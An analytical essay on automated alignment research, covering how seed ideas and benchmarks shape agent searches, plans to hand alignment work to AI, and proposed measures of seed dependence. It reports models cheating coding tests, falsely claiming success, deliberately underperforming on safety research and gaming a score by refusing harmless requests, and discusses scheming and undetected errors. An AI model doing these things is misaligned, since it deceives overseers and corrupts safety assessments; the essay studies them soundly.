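The best human ideas for these two failures had ratings of 36 and 41. The filter led the AARs to ratings well beyond those without lowering the benchmark scores. The 11-point gain on sycophancy could be chance, since single runs on it vary widely.

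In the Petri audits, the new method was much safer on power seeking than the one from the ordinary search. On sycophancy it was worse, and barely better than no training at all, even though its benchmark score was higher. This suggests that benchmarks alone can be misleading when judging unusual methods.

These runs are some of the better evidence that an AAR can move away from familiar methods when asked. The openness statement had a similar effect on the coding agents described earlier. But a high rating shows only that a model with a search engine did not find the idea obvious. People may already have published its components, and the AARs in the filtered runs read the same survey as those in the other runs.

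### Why directions may have helped in April but not in August

Chance could explain part of the advantage of assigned directions in April. Wen and colleagues had only one team in each condition, and the August runs show that two identical teams can finish far apart.

The two experiments also tested different kinds of help. The April directions spread the agents across different approaches. In the main August comparison, every AAR in a team had the same detailed idea, which was very unlikely to make their approaches more varied. Only the jailbreak teams with five different ideas resemble the April setup, and their variety soon disappeared.

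Detailed ideas written by Claude had done badly in April's development runs. The human ideas in August were also detailed. They didn't help, but they did no visible harm either, perhaps because abandoning them was allowed.

The problems differed too. Weak-to-strong training had no good standard solution, so a team could gain a lot by trying many approaches. Jailbreaks and sycophancy have well-known remedies, and the August AARs had a survey that described them. Once a team has found the right family of methods, having some members try other families may just waste attempts. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the AARs explored and how well they scored.

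The August AARs also ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6, which may have needed less help to begin with.

The most likely explanation is that assigned directions help when a problem has no established solution and the agents would otherwise all start in the same place. A literature survey can partly replace assigned directions when people have already studied the problem. Neither experiment tested this directly. A direct test would give the August teams vague and varied directions, with and without the survey.

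### The benchmarks mattered more than the ideas

Chen and colleagues also varied the evaluator. One team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of three. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On the two dropped benchmarks, it closed 2.0% on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The held-out benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because the same method closed 69.4% of the headroom there, according to the first version's chart. Results on one held-out test can match those on a narrow benchmark by luck, or because both reward the same behaviour.

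A larger experiment on jailbreaks had the same outcome. Three teams each tried to improve their score on one benchmark, and all three succeeded. But each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the team had not used. The main result therefore depended on the human decision to score several benchmarks together, which applied to both the seeded and unseeded runs.

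In two further searches, the AARs worked on ten kinds of harm at once in much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and their attempts were scored with Petri. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 points, partly because it made the model refuse harmless requests. People had anticipated this and added a check for it, without which the search would have chosen this less useful model. The best attempt that passed the check scored 21.6 points.

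The first version of the paper said that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". The latest version refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations that people specify in advance. The new wording is more accurate because people can choose the wrong measure before a run as well as misjudge the result afterwards. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports from three case studies that the measures agents improve often fail to capture what matters in the alignment question. The ten failures are also a favourable case because benchmarks exist for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concerns research where convincing results could hide errors that neither people nor agents notice.

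### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The last experiment was closer to how an AI company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet worked on all ten failures at once and could write training data but not change the training method. Petri scored each attempt, and further checks rejected attempts that made any failure significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made Opus more aware of being tested.

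In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets.

However, Chen and colleagues say the early version had already received initial supervised training with alignment-relevant data, though not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The 2,400 examples may have worked so well because they brought out behaviour that this earlier training had prepared. Starting from a version without any alignment training would show how much the examples can do alone.

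The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the Petri audit, which guided this search but was an independent test in the main study. Part of the score could therefore be luck or adaptation to this audit.

Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but production training has to cover far more than the ten failures this solution targeted. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model may go through before release.

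## What this means for plans to hand over alignment research

AI companies have planned for years to let one generation of AI do the research that makes the next one safe. The Sonnet experiment was a small version of that plan. How well the plan can work at full scale depends partly on what people must supply before the AI begins.

### The plans from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced the best-known early plan in July 2023. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its new superalignment team, wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. The team would train this researcher with help from other AI systems and check it for dangerous behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then,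 but dissolved the team less than a year later, after Sutskever had left and Leike had left for Anthropic.

The idea outlived the team. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), describes a path on which people control AI systems' motivations and options well enough to use their labour to make the next generation safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out a plan of this kind in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* before criticising it:

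1. Build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that they are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Use these agents to assess the safety of each new generation, and automate more of the research each time.
3. Give the agents primary responsibility for the research once they outperform people at all of the relevant tasks.

The hope is that if each generation of agents is only slightly more capable than the last, older agents can do the research needed to align newer ones.

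Anthropic presents automated alignment research as a way for safety work to keep pace with faster AI development. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028, but these goals cover AI research in general. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has stressed that people will keep oversight as AI helps to build its successors (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

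### How much AI does now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on an index of model capabilities has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

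METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI adds about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress, which would be about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

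Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The number depends heavily on what counts as leading.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

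By late November, however, Kavukcuoglu was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be accurate, because Google released three more Gemini 4 models after the one the October report covers. AI can also do a large share of the work without making the whole process much faster if people's decisions are the slowest step.

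None of these figures separates alignment research from other work, and they measure labour rather than the human ideas that seed it. A person who remains involved might supply the central idea or only correct a file name. An agent could write all the code for a project and still depend entirely on a person's choice of what to measure.

### The argument from missing seeds

If automated research depends on good human seeds, handing over alignment research could achieve less than the companies hope. The worry goes like this:

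1. Automated research mostly refines the human work it starts from.
2. Nobody has good methods for aligning AI systems much more capable than people, so the agents will lack good seeds.
3. Automated alignment research will therefore refine inadequate methods.

The claim about refinement holds better for some seeds than for others. The searches for cache policies mostly stayed with the signals in their starting programs, but GPT-5 improved far beyond a starting program that ordered transactions at random. When a filter required the AARs to propose surprising methods, they found some that did at least as well on the benchmarks. The Riemann and unit distance proofs are stronger counterexamples, because mathematicians had the same literature for decades without finding either.

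Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can reject wrong ideas. In alignment, a strange idea can score well and still hardly work, as the AARs' unusual method for sycophancy did. Current models can propose unfamiliar methods, but this is only useful if somebody can tell which ones work.

There is more agreement that good methods are missing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Bowkis and colleagues explain why success with current models may not carry over to stronger ones. Researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people. These models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive.

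The agents would still have ideas to start from. In 2018 researchers proposed several ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In one, debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. Weak-to-strong training is a more recent approach. Any of these could be a good seed, but nobody can yet test them on the systems they are meant to supervise. Ideas are therefore less scarce than evaluators that could identify the good ones.

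The conclusion also assumes that refining an inadequate method cannot make it adequate. One way around this is to proceed in small steps, so that a method only has to work on a slightly more capable successor, which can improve the method before anyone needs it for something stronger. But every extra step adds a chance of failure. If each hand-over had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten were sound would be only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A failure partway through could also put a misaligned system in charge of the remaining steps.

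### Doing without human ideas

The August runs support one reply to the argument, which is that agents don't need human ideas. Teams that began with an experienced researcher's idea did no better than teams without one, but all the teams had a literature survey and benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast the failures they studied with harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report. On those problems, the AARs would have had no comparable score to improve. In the April experiment, where the problem had no good standard solution, the agents did better with human directions, although that was a single comparison.

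Agents can also produce seeds for one another. Alpöge and Claude built on a result that an OpenAI model had found weeks earlier, and the AARs read each other's findings throughout their runs. If this works in alignment, agents could eventually make up for today's shortage of human methods.

Later agents could also inherit mistakes. A proof assistant keeps false theorems out of the mathematics that later proofs build on, whereas a convincing but wrong alignment result could end up in the survey that every new agent reads. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent their own measures of progress, as people invented PGR. They think these measures would be more likely than human ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot, and each flaw would affect all the research that tries to raise the score.

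A more practical reply is to divide the work, so that people supply the problems and the evaluators while agents look for methods. This fits the August results, where changing the benchmarks mattered much more than adding a human idea.

If people decide what to measure and agents develop the methods, the human work limits how much faster the research can go. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two to decide what to measure and eight to develop a method. Even if agents could do the eight weeks of work instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it could go at most five times as fast unless agents also helped decide what to measure. This division of labour also makes the whole project depend on the quality of the evaluators.

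### Why a flawed evaluator is worse than a weak method

Suppose researchers want a model to answer questions honestly, but their test mistakenly counts a refusal as an honest answer. They could end up with any of three training methods:

| Training method | Honest answers | Refusals | Score on a correct test | Score on the flawed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak method | 30% | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| Good method | 80% | 5% | 80 | 85 |
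| Teach the model to refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

An agent can work its way up from the weak method to the good one if the test is correct, and giving it more time helps. If the test is flawed, an agent will tend towards a model that refuses everything, even when it starts from the good method, and more time does harm.

A flawed test is also harder to notice than a weak method, because a weak method scores low while a flawed test produces the rising scores everyone hoped for. Comparing runs from different starting methods would not reveal the flaw, because the same test would score all of them. This is why one of the August searches needed a separate check for refusals of harmless requests.

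### Errors that reviewers cannot see

In the honesty example, anyone who read the model's answers would find the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where looking at the result is not enough. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to define exactly what makes something one.

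Their argument is about the final product of an alignment programme, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. Choosing what to measure is one part of this work that is hard to supervise. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the real system.

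Human researchers make mistakes here too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why those of AI agents could be harder to find:

- Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is facing a test.
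- Agents produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

Current models already show some warning signs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

In most sciences, later work usually corrects the errors that reviewers miss. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a new theory led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, a company might rely on a mistaken assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

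None of this requires an agent to sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside, but it has become less hypothetical since they wrote. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points to a report in which OpenAI disclosed catching GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming. If the papers all depend on the same assumption, treating them as independent makes the AI look much safer than it is.

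Suppose that before reading the papers, we think there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds that it is not scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the results would not be evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. Ten more papers with the same assumption would lower it only to 5.0%.

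Shared seeds are one source of correlated errors. Agents that read the same survey, improve the same metric and run on the same model may all be wrong for the same reason. A large body of automated research can therefore look like many independent confirmations when much of it comes from a single earlier paper, as with the AARs' methods for sycophancy.

The argument does not establish how often this would happen. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons and examples but do not measure how many errors reviewers miss. To help find out, they suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents.

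### Two possible remedies

Human approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, so training agents on more of it will not fix the problem. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

One is *generalisation*, which means training agents on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could practise by predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests do not measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. It is also hard to confirm that the skill has carried over, because people cannot reliably judge the agent's work on the real task. A good theory of how models generalise would help, but researchers do not have one yet.

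The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, which includes debate and other ways of breaking a hard question into easier ones. This reduces the judgement needed but does not remove it. For example, someone still has to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to combine answers that are uncertain and correlated, as with the ten papers.

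Both remedies would need testing on problems where somebody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. Researchers could then check whether a form of oversight helps non-experts reach the experts' conclusions.

### Where seed dependence matters most

Alignment research covers several kinds of work, and they do not all need the same human work as a seed. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, which is designing and running experiments, from conceptual research, which is working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The third kind, direct work, is making a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt classes empirical research as science and direct work as engineering.

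| Type of work | Example | Most important human seed |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Finding a training method that improves a benchmark | The evaluator |
| Conceptual research | Deciding what a benchmark for honesty should measure | The literature and the problem formulation |
| Direct work | Checking training data, or monitoring a model during training | The model that does the work |

The column on seeds is an inference from the evidence on automated search, not part of Cotton-Barratt's scheme. Nearly all of that evidence concerns empirical research. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to become good at empirical research anyway, because it needs much the same skills as making AI more capable. He therefore sees little need to speed up its automation, and more need for people to specify which numbers the agents should improve.

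Seed dependence is probably most serious in conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. Conceptual work has no reliable signal of progress, so an agent cannot try a thousand ideas and keep the best. It has to rely on its own judgement and what it has learned from people. A conceptual mistake would also become a mistake in the evaluator for later empirical work.

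Direct work depends on a different seed, the AI's existing character, which people would have shaped through earlier training. Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI that reflects on its own values and helps decide how training should change them. He thinks this might work even if its values were not yet robustly good, as long as it cared enough about being aligned and was honest with itself. An AI that cared too little about alignment at the start could lead itself in the wrong direction, and he acknowledges that it would be hard to be confident about the starting conditions.

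### Making the number go up

frmsaul uses a simpler distinction, taken from Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* "Number-go-up" tasks have a numerical result that anyone can verify easily, such as how well a model resists jailbreaks. People could give these tasks even to an AI they do not fully trust, because they can check the score. They would still have to decide which numbers matter. It is also hard to find a number for some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

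frmsaul proposes a large, general benchmark for such work, provisionally called AISafetyResearchBench. It would show which safety research tasks people can safely delegate, and to which models. It could also give AI companies a reason to compete on safety research, and help to reveal models that deliberately perform badly at it.

This partly conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's view that empirical alignment research needs no special push. If a model's skill at safety research rises with its other abilities, a dedicated benchmark is less urgent. But the GPT-6 Astra case suggests that a model can have the ability without using it, so a benchmark could be valuable even if it did not make any model better at research. A low score alone would not show that a model had unused ability, since the model might lack the skill. Researchers would need to compare the score with the model's performance on similar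 tasks unrelated to safety.

A benchmark made only of tasks where agents try to raise a given score would not show whether they can supply the evaluators themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR tried to test this by having models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

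This result is a reason not to hand over the design of evaluators yet, even to agents that are good at improving a score. But it comes from only two tasks, the researchers' standards for a useful evaluation may be unusually high, and newer models may do better. AISafetyResearchBench could include tasks like METR's, but its results would then depend on expert judgement rather than the easy verification that makes number-go-up tasks attractive.

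## How to measure dependence on a seed

Studies of automated research report the effect of a seed in different ways, such as a gain over a baseline, a narrowing gap or a failure to reach a threshold. This makes it hard to tell whether safety research depends on its seeds more than program search does, or whether the dependence shrinks as models improve. Four measures would make the results easier to compare.

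Suppose a search makes *B* proposals. Let *S*(*B*) be the average final score of runs that start from a seed, and *U*(*B*) the average for runs without it.

| Measure | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | *S*(*B*) − *U*(*B*) | The score lost by taking the seed away |
| Slope | *b* in: final score = *a* + *b* × starting score | 0 if the search forgets where it started, 1 if a better start keeps its whole advantage |
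| Catch-up budget | The smallest *E* for which *U*(*B* + *E*) ≥ *S*(*B*) | The extra proposals an unseeded search needs |
| Structural distance | Edits that turn the seed into the winner ÷ length of the longer program | 0 if they are identical, 1 if they share nothing |

These are proposals, but each adapts an existing measure. The removal effect and the catch-up budget closely resemble measures used in transfer learning, the study of whether training on one task helps with another. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a transfer ratio, which divides final performance with the earlier training by final performance without it, and a time to threshold, the time a system takes to reach a given score.

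A difference is safer than a ratio here because many evaluators score on a scale with an arbitrary zero. In the radio study, searches that started from the expert's rule averaged 0.677 and searches from scratch averaged 0.327, a ratio of 2.07. Adding 1 to every score would lower the ratio to 1.26, even though the controllers were the same, while the difference would stay at 0.350.

### The removal effect in the radio study

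That difference, 0.350, is the removal effect of the expert's rule. Each average comes from ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.045 and 0.192, so the standard error is √(0.045²/10 + 0.192²/10), or about 0.06. A 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.49. The same calculation works for the other seeds that Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari tested:

| Seed | Removal effect | Standard error |
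|---|---|---|
| Fixed-threshold program | 0.202 | 0.09 |
| Greedy program | 0.281 | 0.07 |
| "Prompting" program | 0.109 | 0.07 |
| Expert rule | 0.350 | 0.06 |
| Champion of an earlier search | 0.385 | 0.06 |

Only the prompting program's effect is small enough to plausibly be due to chance. But all five rows use the same ten unseeded runs, so if those runs did worse than usual by chance, every effect in the table is too large.

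The removal effect can be large even when the search barely improves the seed. The expert's rule scores 0.613 without any search, so a search that returned it unchanged would still have a removal effect of 0.286. The actual search added only 0.064 to the rule's score.

The removal effect also depends on how many runs people do. Unseeded runs varied about four times as much as runs from the expert's rule, so picking the best of several runs raises the unseeded score more. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of ten unseeded runs would average about 0.62 and the best of ten seeded runs about 0.75. The removal effect would then be about 0.12, roughly a third of the figure for single runs.

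Measured results can change this way too. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the method EvoX had the lowest expected score from a single run (1.19, against 1.33 and 1.50) but the highest score when they kept the best of 40 runs (1.82, against 1.52 and 1.59). They didn't compare seeds, but a comparison of seeds could also reverse with the number of runs. A study of seed dependence should therefore report the removal effect at several budgets and for several numbers of runs.

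The measurement should also cover several tasks. Friedrich and Wagner (2014), in *Seeding the Initial Population of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested two ways of seeding five classical algorithms on 48 problems, before language models wrote the candidates. Seeding helped much more on some families of problems than on others, and the benefit also depended on the algorithm. The removal effect of 0.350 was measured on one radio task with one small model, so it is weak evidence about searches in general.

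### The slope, and why four seeds are too few

For four of the seeds in the radio study, these are the scores on the traces that guided the search:

| Seed | Starting score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy program | 0.204 | 0.564 |
| "Prompting" program | 0.297 | 0.394 |
| Expert rule | 0.541 | 0.617 |
| Champion of an earlier search | 0.678 | 0.681 |

The best-fitting line is final score = 0.39 + 0.40 × starting score. On this line, a seed that starts 0.10 ahead of another finishes 0.04 ahead, so about 40% of its lead remains after the search.

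The estimate is very fragile. Its standard error is 0.28, and with only four points the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.6. The data are compatible both with a search whose result doesn't depend on its seed and with one that keeps the whole advantage of a better seed. The slope falls to 0.23 without the prompting program and rises to 0.77 without the greedy program.

More runs from the same four seeds would not solve this, because the seeds differ in more than their scores. Those other differences are probably why the greedy program overtook the prompting program. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolved algorithms for ranking search results, found that seeds with a restrictive structure kept the search close to the original formula, while seeds with a freer structure led to less obvious improvements.

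A better test would use seeds that differ only in quality. The researchers tried nine versions of the expert's rule while tuning it, and these could serve as the seeds because they have the same structure. The slope across them would show how well a search recovers from bad constants. To see how well it recovers from a bad design, researchers would need a second set of seeds with different structures and similar scores.

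The slope also has a built-in bias. Most searches keep the best program found so far, so a search that never improved on its seed would have a slope of exactly 1. Ma and colleagues note that their own system's best score never decreases because the system keeps the best solution, and that this alone does not show that the model proposing the changes has improved. Researchers should therefore report the average improvement alongside the slope.

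The idea of the slope comes from *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024). The study gave a language model a text to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from, passed the result to another copy of the model, and repeated this 50 times. It then fitted a line that predicts a property of the last text, such as its toxicity, from the same property of the first. The flatter the line, the more strongly the chain pulls every text towards the same value. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were open-ended. For each model and task, the study used 20 starting texts, far more than the radio study, and ran five chains from each. Its chains also had no rule for keeping the best version, so a text could drift in either direction.

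With only two seeds, the slope is the final gap divided by the starting gap. For the two starting programs that Ma and colleagues compared, the slope is 0.007/0.013, or about 0.54, but each figure comes from a single run.

### The price of catching up

A company that wants to automate research may care less about the lost score than about what it would take to make up for it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a calculator. They estimated how much computing it would take to train a model to the same performance without the technique, and divided this by the computing actually used. For example, a model with tools matched or beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train,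 so they put the gain at more than 20-fold. They could often give only a lower bound like this, because nobody had trained a model of exactly the right size.

Catch-up budgets will often be lower bounds too. In the radio study, the unseeded searches were still far behind after 64 proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of about 18 unseeded runs would, on average, match the average seeded run, which scores 1.82 standard deviations above the unseeded average. Eighteen runs use 1,152 proposals, 1,088 more than a single run, so the catch-up budget would be roughly 1,088. This is probably too low, since it assumes that people can tell which of the 18 controllers is best.

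One long run might also do better or worse than 18 short ones. Oved and colleagues found that the best way to divide a fixed budget depends on the method. On a scheduling task with a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. A fair catch-up budget should be divided in whichever way works best for the unseeded search.

Some searches may never catch up. In the search for cache policies, Poudel and colleagues ran 500 iterations from their worst seed without coming near the score of their good seed. This result should be reported as "more than 500" iterations, since the run gives no evidence of where the search would have ended.

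People must also decide whether to count the work that went into the seed. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes *weak transfer*, which leaves out earlier training, from *strong transfer*, which includes it in the total. Nearly every comparison of seeded and unseeded searches leaves out the work on the seed. But a thousand extra proposals from a small model could well cost less than the expert's time. In that case, the search would depend heavily on the seed when both searches get the same budget, but people could still replace the seed with a longer search.

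### How far the winner moved

The other three measures use scores, which cannot show whether a search found a new method or tuned the old one. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) offers two useful ways to compare the programs themselves, which it applies to small programs that steer an agent around a grid. The first counts the words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one program into the other. The second reduces each program to a skeleton before comparing them, keeping the control flow but replacing every specific action, direction or sensor with a general label.

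Suppose the seed tells the agent to turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise move forward, and the winner tells it to turn right if there is a hazard to the left and otherwise do nothing. In their language, each program has five words (ignoring punctuation):

- Seed: IF, IS_WALL, FORWARD, TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD
- Winner: IF, IS_HAZARD, LEFT, TURN_RIGHT, NO_OP

The search changed four of the five words, so the distance between the two programs is 0.8. But it kept the skeleton, a condition followed by two actions, so the distance between skeletons is 0.

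Gurkan and colleagues measured distances between successive programs rather than from a seed to the winning program. They ran chains in which models changed a program 300 times, and they accepted every valid change without scoring it. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Random changes made by a classical method did not converge this way.

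A winner may resemble its seed only because the model tends to write programs of that form, so unseeded winners provide a baseline for its distance from the seed. If the seeded winner is 0.3 from the seed and unseeded winners average 0.6 from the same seed, starting from the seed halved the distance. If both are at 0.6, the seed had no visible effect on the distance.

Even with a baseline, the distance between two programs' code can misrepresent how much their ideas differ. The repair to the radio controller changed one number and more than doubled its score on the search traces, while renaming every variable in a program would produce a large distance without changing what the program does. Comparing behaviour would help in both cases. For the radio controllers, researchers could count how often the seed and the winner fund the same services.

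### The seed inside the model

Each of these measures needs a run without the seed. The hardest seed to remove is what a model learned from the literature in training, because that knowledge is spread across billions of parameters that also store grammar, arithmetic and coding. There is also usually no record of which papers affected a given answer.

The easiest approach is to prompt the model to ignore some of its knowledge. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model prompted to answer as if it were 2019 might advise a company to prepare for remote work without mentioning the pandemic, so a reader could easily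 miss that the advice drew on later knowledge.

### Models that have read only old texts

A more thorough approach is to train a model only on texts from before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of compute, but on web text. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. Comparing the two models comes close to testing what happens when all modern writing is removed from the training data.

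In one test, Levine and colleagues gave a series of such pairs a few example programs in Python, a language from decades after the cutoff, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the old-text models solved a few, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that shifts letters forward by five places and changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift. This goes slightly beyond the training texts, but the examples in the prompt were themselves a strong seed.

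The old-text models did much worse than their twins on this test, but missing knowledge is not the only reason. Their training texts came from scans, and the usual software misreads many words. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30% as efficiently from such transcriptions as from human ones, and about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Poor transcription can therefore make an old-text model do worse than its twin, which would inflate the removal effect. However, talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and work with numbers, so poor transcription did not hold it back everywhere.

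Later knowledge still gets in. The talkie model knows some details of the Second World War, and a smaller version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several such models on a collection of 2,344 historical events. These are the results for the 1,744 events that they could turn into usable questions, with answers counted as correct if they showed real knowledge of the event, even with the wrong year:

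| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, after chat training | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version on exact recall | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last row shows why a low leakage rate can be misleading. The test found no knowledge of later events in TimeCapsuleLLM, but it found almost no knowledge of earlier events either, so it could hardly have detected a leak.

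Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, traced two of its leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of old journals. These volumes had passed the date filter because libraries may date a journal by the year its first volume appeared. A leak rate below 1% is good enough for many historical questions, but it is less reassuring for a test of discovery, because a single misdated volume could contain the discovery.

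Chat training can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge the talkie model's answers, and the smaller version wrote in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by building every training answer from words in a historical source passage. Their model is also worse at exact recall, with 6.2% of earlier events recalled against talkie's 34.5%.

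None of these models could do alignment research, which hardly existed before 2000. Luo and colleagues mention other families of models with a training cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2022 would not have been trained on the 2023 paper that introduced weak-to-strong training, so researchers could use it to test whether an agent would arrive at those methods without the paper. But the largest of these models has 4 billion parameters, the same size as the student in the April experiment, and is far weaker than the Claude models that ran that experiment.

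### Forgetting, new problems and searches for predecessors

It might be possible to remove one result from a strong model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a known theorem and everything that leads directly to it, then giving it basic tools and asking it to derive the theorem again. A proof assistant would check the answer. If the forgetting worked, success would be good evidence that the model had really derived the theorem. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the procedure might have damaged the model's general ability to reason. A control would help, such as asking the model to derive a theorem of similar difficulty that the procedure did not target.

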